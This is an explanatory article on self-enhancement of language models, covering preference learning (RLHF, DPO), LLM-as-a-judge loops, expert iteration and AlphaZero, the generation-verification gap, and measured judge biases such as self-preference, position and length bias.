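# Self-Enhancement of Language Models: Improvement Through Feedback from the Model Itself or from Several Models

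## What self-enhancement is and how one round feeds the next

Self-enhancement is a family of methods for improving large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, using feedback from the model itself or from other models of similar ability, with little feedback from people. Typically, the model writes several answers to a question, and a model (often the same one) compares them. The better answers are used to train the next version, which then repeats the procedure. Some variants only revise the answer and leave the model unchanged.

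*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for the interest in such methods. Expert-written data is expensive and scarce, and once a model does a task about as well as its supervisors, their feedback may carry too little information to improve it further. An AI judge is cheap and available at any scale, but most of the research on self-enhancement depends on whether its verdicts are good enough to learn from.

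### Learning from comparisons

Developers first train a language model to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, they adjust its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) until it gives high probability to each next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of writing. The resulting model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to any answer $y$ given a prompt $x$, and it produces answers by sampling from that distribution. Two samples for the same prompt usually differ, so there are different answers to compare.

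Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are prompts with good answers, and the objective, as in pretraining, is to raise the probability of the text in the data. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* that this method shows the model only good examples, whereas people also learn from bad ones.

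Learning from preferences uses bad examples as well as good ones. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The resulting preference pair consists of the prompt $x$, the chosen answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. The standard way to use them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a supervised fine-tuned model, collect human preferences over its answers, and fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

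To get from scores to choices, the method borrows an old statistical model of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other as

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means 73 percent and a lead of two points 88 percent. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. In the last stage of RLHF the language model $\pi_\theta$ maximises

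$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, normally the one from supervised fine-tuning, KL is a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in the answers. Both matter a good deal more once the procedure runs in a loop.

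Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: for any reward $r$, the model that maximises the objective above is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \,\big/\, Z(x).$$

That is, take the reference model's probabilities, multiply each by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescale by $Z(x)$ so that they sum to one. The trouble is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to estimate. But solving the equation for the reward turns it into an additive term, $\beta \log Z(x)$, that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences, the term cancels. What remains is a loss with no separate reward in it. Write $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$,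 where both probabilities are those of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The loss, averaged over the preference pairs, is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The quantity $\hat r$ serves as the reward. It is high for an answer that the model in training makes more likely than the reference model does. Before the first training step the two models are identical, so both ratios equal one and each pair contributes $\log 2$, about 0.69, to the loss. Training lowers the loss by raising the reward of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one. Each pair's gradient is weighted by $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$, which is large when the rejected answer has the higher reward and small when the chosen answer does.

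That weighting causes a problem when some labels are wrong. Suppose the model has learned from most of the data that correct answers are preferred to incorrect ones, but a few pairs carry the opposite label. Each of those pairs then gets more weight than a correctly labelled one. Huang and colleagues point out that the usual training methods assume their labels are correct. Supervised fine-tuning treats each token in the data as the right one, and RLHF assumes human preferences contain no errors. They had in mind people judging work beyond their competence, but a model's judgments are noisy labels too.

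The DPO loss does not depend on who compared the answers, so a model can replace the human labeller. Researchers call this LLM-as-a-judge, where LLM stands for large language model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the core idea as giving a model instructions on how to judge, a prompt and two answers, much as one would instruct a person. Its sample prompt comes from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. It tells the judge to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, to write a short explanation, and then to name the better answer or declare a tie. It also tells the judge to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, all of which can sway such judges.

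A judge can also score answers one at a time. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) prompted the judge to give each answer up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. They then used the totals to form the preference pairs.

### The definition and its two branches

The term self-enhancement comes from work on superalignment, the problem of keeping AI systems that surpass human ability in line with human goals and values. *Research on Superalignment Should Advance Now* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a problem of obtaining training signals, because it is unclear how to get a set of tasks with good solutions when no person can solve the tasks. One proposal is sandwiching, in which people work with an AI system and make the judgments themselves. Another is weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker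 model supervises a stronger one. A third is self-enhancement, in which an AI system improves its own solutions using feedback from itself or from several systems of similar capability, with minimal human supervision.

Kim and colleagues divide the approach into two branches. In self-refinement, a single system writes an answer $y^t$, criticises it and rewrites it as $y^{t+1}$, repeating this until the answer stops changing. When this happens only in the model's context, without changing its parameters, they call it in-context alignment. Refinement can also alternate with fine-tuning, which uses the improved answer $y^{t+1}$ to update the model from $A_t$ to a better $A_{t+1}$. They call this learning from AI feedback.

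In collective enhancement, several models arrive at an answer together. They may debate until they agree, with no human judge, answer independently and take a majority vote, or play assigned roles in a simulated social setting. Reaching the same solution by several routes should raise confidence in it, provided the models do not share the same mistakes. Models built from similar data may well share them. When developers then train on the agreed answer, it serves as a pseudo-label, which means that training treats it as correct because the models agree on it, without anyone having checked.

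Yang and colleagues use a different definition, based on two properties, for what they call self-improvement. Autonomy means that the process runs without ongoing human annotation or correction. Continuity means that each round uses the results of earlier rounds to build stronger training signals for the next, so that the gains accumulate. This definition allows external teacher models, verifiers, critics and reward models, as long as the loop runs on its own once deployed.

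The two definitions overlap, but each includes cases the other excludes. A single majority vote among five copies of a model is self-enhancement for Kim and colleagues, but it fails Yang and colleagues' test of continuity because nothing carries over to a later round. A fully automatic loop in which a much stronger model grades the answers passes both of Yang and colleagues' tests, but it falls outside Kim and colleagues' definition because the feedback does not come from a system of similar capability. This difference affects how to interpret results. If a student model improves under a stronger teacher, the teacher may simply have passed on what it knew. Self-enhancement is interesting because it raises the question of where the extra quality comes from, and that question arises only when the judge is no better than the model it judges.

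### One round, step by step

In the versions that retrain, a round runs as follows. Write $A_t$ for the model at the start of round $t$.

1. A person or a model supplies a set of prompts.
2. $A_t$ writes several answers to each prompt.
3. A judge scores the answers or compares them in pairs. The judge may be $A_t$ itself under a judging prompt.
4. The verdicts turn the answers into a training set $S_t$. It may hold only the best answers, for supervised fine-tuning, or chosen and rejected answers, for DPO.
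5. Training on $S_t$ produces $A_{t+1}$.
6. $A_{t+1}$ answers the next prompts, and usually judges them as well.

In the self-rewarding procedure of Yuan and colleagues, for instance, the model writes four answers to each prompt and scores each answer three times because its scores vary between readings. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores form a preference pair. If the two averages are equal, the procedure discards the pair. The first such round yielded 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

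The new model changes the next round in several ways. Its answers differ from its predecessor's, so the judge has to evaluate new material. If the model is its own judge, the standard of judgment changes too. If the developers use DPO with the latest model as the reference, the reference point for the penalty also changes each round, so a small penalty in each round doesn't firmly limit how far the model can move from the original over many rounds.

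A stripped-down version of the loop shows how much depends on what the judge knows. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, takes the reward for an answer to be its log-probability under the current model, $r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$, and resets the reference model to the current one in every round. Training then fits the difference between two answers' rewards directly, with a squared loss, in place of a yes-or-no label. Putting this reward into the closed-form solution of Rafailov and colleagues gives

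$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}.$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the model gives them probabilities 0.60 and 0.40, and $\beta = 1$. The probability of the more likely answer rises to 0.69 after one round, 0.84 after two and 0.96 after three, whether that answer is right or wrong. This shift towards answers that already have high probability is called sharpening in the theoretical literature, and it helps exactly when the model's most likely answer tends to be the better one.

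### Expert iteration and AlphaZero

Kim and colleagues trace the approach back to programs that learned board games by playing against themselves, and to expert iteration. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration on Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. The method combines an apprentice, a neural network that proposes a move at once, with an expert, a slow tree search that plays out thousands of continuations before choosing a move.

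In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to generate positions, the expert finds a better move for each one, and a new apprentice learns to imitate the expert. The new apprentice then strengthens the expert by guiding its search towards promising moves. Both steps worked in experiments on Hex. After training on moves from a plain tree search, the apprentice network played about as well as that search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When the network guided the search, the guided version beat the plain one in 97 percent of games. Guidance made the search about twice as slow, but the extra time cannot account for the gain, since doubling the number of simulations in the plain search won only 56 percent of games. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes the result as a cycle of mutual improvement and counts AlphaZero's tree search as the same kind of improvement step.

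DeepMind's AlphaZero extended the method from Go to chess and shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that gives both move probabilities and an estimate of who will win. A search guided by the network picks the moves for both sides. The rules of the game determine the final outcome, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training brings the network's estimate closer to that outcome and its move probabilities closer to the choices of the search. The updated network then plays the next games. DeepMind (2017) described the same dynamic in AlphaGo Zero, its Go-only predecessor, where every iteration makes the system slightly stronger and raises the quality of the games it learns from next.

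Two features of these programs do not automatically carry over to language models. The first is search, which uses extra computation to find a better move than the network would have proposed alone. Anthony and colleagues note that the gap between the apprentice and the improved expert limits how much one round can gain. The counterpart for language models is the generation-verification gap, the improvement available when a model filters or reweights its answers by its own judgments. The second feature is a reliable way to determine the result. Even when AlphaZero's estimates were poor in the early games, the rules of the game correctly determined who had won, and the estimates were trained against that result. No such rules exist for scoring an essay or a piece of medical advice.

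Some language tasks do come close. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) worked on competition mathematics and programming, where a program can mark an output right or wrong. Their method, ReST-EM, samples many solutions, keeps the correct ones, fine-tunes a model on them and repeats. They describe it as related to expert iteration, with plain sampling instead of search. Its training signal is a verifiable reward from an outside check. Self-enhancement in the strict sense replaces that check with a model's judgment.

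### Design choices

The most consequential choice is probably whether to update the judge. In ordinary RLHF, the judge is a reward model that developers train once and then freeze while the language model changes. Yuan and colleagues regard this as a bottleneck, because a judge that cannot improve eventually limits the model that learns from it. In their procedure, one model both writes and judges the answers, so training on better answers may also improve its judgments, though they expect this effect to level off in practice. The risk of updating the judge is that there is no longer a fixed standard to check errors against. If the judge's preferences drift in the same direction as the answers, scores will keep rising while quality stays the same. A frozen judge avoids this problem, but the answers it scores become steadily less like those its developers tested it on.

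A middle course is to replace the model that generates the training data only after its successor passes a test. AlphaGo Zero generated its games with the best player so far, and a newly trained player replaced it only after winning more than 55 percent of the games in a match between them. AlphaZero dropped the test and always used the latest network. The match was a sound test because the rules of Go determined the winner. A similar match between a language model and its predecessor needs a trustworthy way to pick the winner, which brings back the original problem of finding reliable feedback.

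Developers also choose whether each round's data replace or join the data from earlier rounds. The basic form of expert iteration trains from scratch on new positions and discards the old ones. Because the search is orders of magnitude slower than the training, Anthony and colleagues also tried an online form that pools the data from all rounds, so the apprentice can learn from fewer new moves per round. Pooling saves computation for language models in the same way, but it also keeps answers and verdicts from weaker models in the mix. ReST-EM draws fresh solutions in each round. It also leaves out the human-written solutions that its predecessor, ReST, had mixed in, because they may be hard to get and may not always be the best to learn from.

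Each round of training can start from the latest model, as Yuan and colleagues do, or from the base model using only the newest data, as Singh and colleagues do. Singh and colleagues report that restarting from the base model gives about the same performance on the target task as continuing, and much better performance on related tasks outside the training set. Restarting keeps each round's side effects from accumulating in the parameters, since only the data carry over. Their comparison used tasks with an outside check on correctness, so it gives little evidence of how errors of judgment would accumulate under either approach.

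Methods also differ in how much of the feedback they use in training. ReST-EM weights the log-probability of each solution by its reward, and since the reward is either zero or one, this amounts to supervised fine-tuning on only the correct solutions. DPO also uses the rejected response in each pair and lowers its probability, which extracts more from each comparison but does more damage when the comparison is wrong.

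### What people still supply

Self-enhancement still involves a little human supervision, and actual experiments depend on people at more points than the name suggests. Yang and colleagues envision a future system that humans only bootstrap and that then continues on its own, while Huang and colleagues expect experts to keep supervising a small proportion of cases.

The self-rewarding procedure is a useful case because Yuan and colleagues document its inputs closely. It began with 3,200 human-written examples of instructions and responses. To teach the model to judge, the researchers added 1,630 examples of evaluations. A model wrote these, but the researchers kept only those whose rankings agreed with human rankings of the same answers. People wrote the scoring prompt and so decided what counts as quality. A separate, fixed chat model wrote new instructions from eight examples at a time,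 six of them from the human data. Yuan and colleagues report that its developers used more than a million human annotations to build it. To decide when to stop each DPO run, the researchers saved the model every 200 steps and had Claude 2, a model from another company, compare its answers on 253 validation prompts with those of the previous save.

Other methods change what people contribute but still need human input. In Constitutional AI, developed at Anthropic, people contribute mainly by writing a list of principles that a model uses to criticise and compare answers. ReST-EM needs problems with known answers or tests (7,500 in mathematics and 2,342 in programming), a few worked solutions in the prompt, and a validation set to detect when training no longer helps. Even AlphaZero, which needed no examples of play, relied on people to supply the rules, the search procedure and the length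 of training (700,000 steps).

The decision to stop is easy to overlook in such lists. If a loop's own judge is the only measure of progress, there is no independent sign that further rounds have begun to make the model worse, so someone has to add an outside measurement, if only to choose which round's model to keep.

### The assumption that carries the loop

Everything above rests on the comparisons being informative: when the current model writes two answers of different quality, the judge must favour the better one more often than chance. Let $U(y)$ be the true quality, or utility, of an answer and $\hat U_J(y)$ the judge's estimate of it. For pairs of answers $y_1, y_2$ drawn from $A_t$, the condition is

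$$\Pr\Big[\hat U_J(y_1) - \hat U_J(y_2) > 0 \;\Big|\; U(y_1) - U(y_2) > 0\Big] > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

In debate, AI systems argue for rival solutions and a human decides. With only one AI adviser, the human's estimate of each solution's utility has to be close to the true value. Debate relaxes this requirement because the human only has to compare the solutions, so Kim and colleagues write its condition in terms of utility differences. Extending the idea to an AI judge removes the sound judgment that the human contributes from outside the system in sandwiching, the original setting. An AI judge similar in ability to the answering model may have the same blind spots.

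A condition on differences allows a judge to overrate every answer by the same amount and still produce the right preference pairs, because the shared amount cancels, as $Z(x)$ did in DPO. This qualifies Kim and colleagues' objection that a model overestimates the utility of its successor's answers because of self-preference, the tendency to overrate one's own answers and answers like them. The overestimate does not affect a comparison between two of the successor's answers if it is equal for both. It does harm when it is larger for one of them, for example because that answer is longer or closer to the judge's own style, and when the answers come from different models.

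An idealised example shows what the condition buys. Suppose that every answer is simply correct or incorrect, and that two answers to a prompt are each correct with probability $q$, independently of one another. With probability $q^2$ both are correct, and the chosen one is correct whatever the judge does. With probability $2q(1-q)$ exactly one is correct, and the judge picks it with probability $p$. The chosen answer is therefore correct with probability

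$$q^2 + 2q(1-q)\,p \;=\; q + q(1-q)(2p-1).$$

The gain is the second term on the right. It is positive if $p$ is above one half, zero if $p$ equals one half (the judge is guessing), and negative if $p$ is below one half. We now assume that the next model's answers are correct at exactly the same rate as the chosen answers, and start from $q = 0.60$.

| Round | Steady judge: $p$ | Share correct after the round | Weakening judge: $p$ | Share correct after the round |
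|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.744 | 0.80 | 0.744 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.858 | 0.60 | 0.782 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.931 | 0.45 | 0.765 |

With the steady judge, the model's accuracy rises from 60% to more than 90% after three rounds. With the weakening judge, most of the improvement comes in the first round, and the third reverses some of it. Someone who looked only at the first round could not tell the two cases apart.

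It is a generous assumption that the next model reproduces the distribution of the chosen answers. Supervised fine-tuning on those answers trains the model to match their distribution, though a finite model trained on finite data will miss it somewhat. DPO does not train the model to match that distribution. How far it shifts the probabilities depends on $\beta$ and the length of training, so it can fall short of the chosen distribution or overshoot it.

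The factor $q(1-q)$ matters as much as $p$. It is zero when the answers to a prompt are all correct or all wrong, because the judge then has no better answer to pick. Even with the steady judge, the share of pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer falls from 48 percent at the start to 38 percent after one round, 24 percent after two and 13 percent after three. In the other pairs, the judge will often still prefer one answer, and training on that preference teaches the model style, length or whatever else influenced the judge's choice.

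$p$ can also fall when the judge stays the same. Suppose a judge picks the correct answer 90 percent of the time on half of the prompts and 40 percent of the time on the other half, and the model starts at $q = 0.60$ on both. The model soon answers nearly all prompts in the first half correctly, so few mixed pairs remain there. A growing share of the mixed pairs then comes from the second half, where the judge is usually wrong. The judge's accuracy over all mixed pairs drops from 0.65 in the first round to 0.60, 0.51 and 0.44 in the next three. The model's overall share of correct answers rises from 0.60 to 0.67, 0.71 and 0.72, then slips to 0.70 in the fourth round. On the second half of the prompts, its share of correct answers declines from the first round onward.

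## Measurements of how well models judge answers

Without running the loop, researchers can test whether a judge's comparisons are informative. They collect answers whose quality is known from an oracle (an outside standard such as an answer key, human labels or a stronger model) and count how often the judge agrees with the oracle. The results depend heavily on whose answers the judge sees, which explains some of the disagreement in this literature.

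### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, came closest to measuring what the loop needs. They let a model score its own answers and measured how much better the answers became when those scores decided which ones to keep. Let $u(x,y)$ be the oracle's rating, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\hat u(x,y)$ be the model's own score. A rule $w$ turns scores into weights, for instance 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. Filtering changes the model's distribution from $\pi$ to

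$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, w\big(\hat u(x,y)\big),$$

and the generation-verification gap is the resulting gain in quality:

$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_w}\big[u(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[u(x,y)\big].$$

It equals what one round would gain if the next model reproduced the filtered answers exactly.

The name suggests a difference between two skills, but a judge can be right more often than not and still have no gap. Suppose 60 of a model's 100 answers are correct. A judge that approves all of them is right 60 percent of the time and improves nothing. A judge that approves 80 percent of the correct answers and 40 percent of the wrong ones keeps 48 correct and 16 wrong. Of the answers that remain, 75 percent are correct, so the gap is 15 points. More generally, if the share of correct answers is $q$ and the judge approves correct answers at rate $a$ and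 wrong ones at rate $b$,

$$\text{gap} = \frac{q(1-q)(a-b)}{qa + (1-q)b}.$$

The gap is positive exactly when the judge is more likely to approve a correct answer than a wrong one. The factor $q(1-q)$, which also limits the gain from pairwise comparisons, appears here too. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room left for improvement. In the example, the relative gap is 0.15 / 0.40, or 37.5 percent.

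They measured the gap in seven families of base models (models that have only been pretrained) on mathematics problems, factual questions and Sudoku puzzles, using several ways of judging. In the simplest, the model reads a question with an answer, and the score is the probability it gives to the word "correct". In another, the model reasons in writing before it gives a verdict or a score. In a third, the model compares answers in pairs and the winners advance, as in a knockout tournament.

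The relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. Larger models therefore corrected a larger share of their own errors, which is encouraging for self-enhancement. Song and colleagues report mostly small, positive gaps for Qwen-2 with half a billion parameters and Llama-2 with seven billion, although they describe the smallest models as having no gap.

On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the gap was close to zero. On Sudoku, only the largest models improved. The Sudoku result shows that most models can fail to carry out a check that is easy in principle, in this case confirming that no digit repeats in a row, column or box.

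Song and colleagues also had models judge other models' answers. For a given judge, the gap shrank as the answering model improved, so a gap measured at the start of a loop poorly predicts the gap a few rounds later.

### Calculations and remembered facts

A model can often check a calculation using the calculation itself. Solving an equation may take several steps, but checking a proposed root only requires substituting the number and seeing whether the two sides agree. Rereading a written derivation can also expose a wrong step. If a model simply answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney, there are no steps to re-examine, and the judge has to rely on the same memory that produced the error. An association strong enough to make the model generate "Sydney" may well be strong enough to make it accept that answer.

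That would explain the result on Natural Questions. On the other hand, people often recognise a name on a list that they could not recall, and the same may be true of models, because accepting or rejecting a candidate is a choice between two options, while producing the answer means picking the right sequence of tokens out of a huge number. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested this in *The Future of Facts* with 150 invented facts, for example that a made-up substance cures a made-up disease. They fine-tuned eight open models, two sizes from each of four families, on ten paraphrases of every fact. During training, they checked whether each model could produce the answer, accept it when asked, and reject a wrong one.

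All eight models could verify facts before they could state them. This gap usually disappeared with more training, but it reappeared when the researchers went on to train the models on unrelated facts. Recall collapsed, while checking declined more slowly and levelled off. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the original answers with new ones. The models then produced the new answer but accepted both the new and the old one as correct, so a judge in that state can't tell a current answer from an outdated one.

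Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models on closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The averages below are for low reasoning effort.

| Model | Produces the right answer | Accepts the right answer | Rejects a wrong answer | Average of the two checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
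| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The gap they report for these models is the last column minus the first. This is a different quantity from the gap of Song and colleagues, and chance inflates it, because random guessing would score 0.50 in the last column. GPT 5.4 Nano has the largest gap in the table, 0.39, even though its checks are worse than random guessing. More reasoning did not help GPT 5.4 much. At medium effort, its recall stayed at 0.45 and it became more likely to accept answers. It accepted 90 percent of right answers but rejected only 61 percent of wrong ones.

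Davidson and colleagues dispute the earlier null result. They argue that the models may have encountered the facts in Natural Questions often enough for recall to catch up with recognition, which would explain the missing gap. That may be right, but most of their tests supply the candidates from outside, and the wrong ones are random alterations of the truth, such as a basketball score changed by up to ten points. In self-enhancement, the wrong candidate is the model's own mistake, which is by construction plausible to the model. The right answer must also appear among the model's samples, so recognising a fact that the model never produces does not help. The two findings are compatible, because recognition can be better than recall on half-learned facts without making self-enhancement much more effective.

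### Self-preference

Self-preference matters when a judge compares its own answer with one from another source. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reports that this bias grew with the judge's ability to recognise its own writing.

This bias is hard to measure because a strong model's answer is often better than its rival's, so the model should often prefer its own. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) used human choices as the standard, taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. It measured bias as how often a judge agreed with people who preferred the judge's own answer, minus how often it agreed with people who preferred the rival's. GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of the 1,960 cases where people preferred its answer (94 percent) and in 118 of the 278 where they preferred the rival's (42 percent),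 for a bias of 0.52. Three of the eight judges had negative scores, which means they underrated their own answers.

That figure probably overstates GPT-4's bias, because human labels contain errors too. Suppose a model's answer is better in 90 of 100 pairs, and people mislabel one pair in ten at random. They would then prefer the model's answer in 82 pairs and its rival's in 18, and 9 of those 18 labels would be wrong. A flawless judge would agree with people in 81 of the 82 pairs and in 9 of the 18, so its bias on this measure would be 0.49, almost the same as GPT-4's.

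Later studies accounted for answer quality when measuring self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers to separate deserved self-preference from the harmful kind, in which the judge favours its own wrong answer. Stronger models preferred themselves more, but much of that preference was deserved. The harmful kind persisted mainly on questions that the judge had answered badly. For open-ended tasks, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared a judge's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgments that stand in for true quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) took the average rank that outside judges gave a medical answer and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. Because every judge ranked the same text, differences in quality cancelled out.

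An answer key alone can't show whether a judge favors its own answers. A judge that gets a question wrong may be unable to tell which answer is right, and will then pick its own wrong answer fairly often by guessing. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by taking cases in which the judge's answer was the inferior one, replacing it with another model's equally inferior answer, and asking the judge again. Only the difference between the two results counts as self-preference, because the second comparison doesn't include the judge's own answer.

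The correction removed much of the measured bias. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters favoured its own inferior answer with an average probability of 37.6 percent before the correction, and 4.9 points remained afterwards. Across reproductions of four earlier papers, about half of the results lost statistical significance. The remaining bias looks real, and in the Qwen2.5 family it grows with model size. From 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the uncorrected figure falls from 49.8 to 22.3 percent, while the corrected one rises from about zero to 11.9 points. The small judges seem to have been guessing, and the large ones guessed less but favoured themselves more. The trend needs confirmation because it comes from one model family on one dataset, with a panel of other models as the oracle.

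The control may also explain why two papers disagree about reasoning. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that harmful self-preference falls when the judge writes out long reasoning before its verdict, but Roytburg and colleagues find only limited evidence of this once they apply the control. If reasoning mostly makes the judge more accurate, it would lower the self-preference measured without the control but leave the judge's preference for its own work largely intact.

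When a model judges two of its own answers, a bias that favours both equally does not affect which one it picks. Wataoka and colleagues propose that self-preference arises because models favour text with low perplexity, meaning text to which they assign high probability, and a model's own answers tend to have low perplexity for it. Most of the open models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, whether or not the judge had written them. (They could not test GPT-4, which does not expose the necessary probabilities.) Two answers from one model can differ in perplexity, so a judge with this bias would favour the one with lower perplexity, and training on its verdicts would lead to sharpening.

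Using a different model as the judge helps less if it is closely related to the model being judged. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges favoured models from their own family or models that behave like them. At least one of these studies found this after adjusting for quality.

### Position and length

Position bias is a preference for whichever answer appears in a particular position, often the first. The usual correction is to judge each pair in both orders, then either average the scores or keep only the pairs on which the two verdicts agree.

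Position bias affects close pairs most, as a simple logistic model illustrates. Let the judge's log-odds of choosing the better answer be $d + b$ when that answer comes first and $d - b$ when it comes second, where $d$ reflects the difference in quality and $b$ the effect of position. With $b = 0.5$ and a clear difference in quality, $d = 2$, the judge picks the better answer with probability 0.92 in one order and 0.82 in the other. For a close pair, $d = 0.2$, the probabilities are 0.67 and 0.43, so the judge is more likely to pick whichever answer comes first. Averaging the two orders gives 0.55, which is only slightly informative. Keeping only pairs that get the same verdict in both orders discards many close pairs and tilts the training data towards easy ones.

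Length bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of quality. *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026) describes the best-known remedy, the regression used in Length-Controlled AlpacaEval. It estimates how much a difference in length changes the judge's preferences, then predicts what they would be if the answers were equally long. This works well for ranking chat models, where the aim is a fair average over many prompts. It does not by itself determine which of two answers should be marked as chosen, so a training loop needs something more, such as pairs of answers of similar length.

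Measurements from 2026 disagree on how serious these biases still are. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias in any of its five LLM judges from that year, but it found length bias in all five when it tested the better of the two answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) covered 21 judges from nine providers, including frontier models released up to April 2026. It found little length bias, below 0.011 for every judge, but a position bias above 0.10 in two judges in commercial use. The two papers used different methods. The length result in *Reliability without Validity* comes from a single set of judging instructions, while *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* counts the verdicts that flip after a rewrite. Developers can't safely assume that the judge they use is free of either bias.

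Those two position-biased judges also had a test-retest reliability above 0.95, meaning they nearly always repeated their verdict when shown the same prompt again. Some loops repeat a prompt and average the results, which reduces random variation but not errors that recur every time.

### Benchmark averages and close pairs

The figure most often quoted for a judge is its raw agreement with human labels. Some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

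$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If chance alone would give 50 percent, an observed 80 percent becomes a kappa of 0.60. *Reliability without Validity*, which rests on about 541,000 judgments, found that this correction lowered every judge's figure on MT-Bench by 34 to 41 points. Rankings were unstable as well, with judges moving by up to 14 places between the three benchmarks in a field of 21. A developer who picks the top judge from one leaderboard may get a mediocre one for the task at hand.

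Average accuracy on a benchmark, even when well corrected, doesn't measure how well a judge will work in a self-enhancement loop. Benchmarks commonly pair answers from different models, and many of those pairs differ plainly in quality. The loop compares two answers by the same model to the same prompt, which are often close. For example, a judge could be right on 95 percent of the clear pairs in a benchmark and 45 percent of the close ones. If 80 percent of the pairs are clear, its overall accuracy is a respectable 85 percent. But if the loop produces only close pairs, the judge will be wrong more often than right, and every round of training on its verdicts will make the model slightly worse.

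The errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly over prompts. According to Roytburg and colleagues, many studies find that a model judges a task better when it is better at doing the task. The judge is therefore weakest on the questions that the model most needs to improve on. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measures twelve kinds of bias only on pairs that the judge originally got right, which is a sensible way to separate bias from plain error. But those pairs are probably easier than average, and bias is less likely to change a judgment when the judge clearly prefers one answer, so the test may understate bias on harder pairs.

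Adding a second judge does not guarantee independent errors. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* compared LLM judges with another type of judge, which it calls typed decision models, and found that the effects of individual prompts on the two groups correlated at 0.95. Prompts that caused errors in one group tended to cause errors in the other.

A better test would draw pairs from the current model, label them with an oracle, judge them in both orders and report accuracy separately for close pairs and hard prompts. Developers would have to repeat it every round, since both the answers and possibly the judge have changed. (A later test of self-reward fidelity, the agreement between a model's scores for its current answers and an oracle's, follows this idea.)

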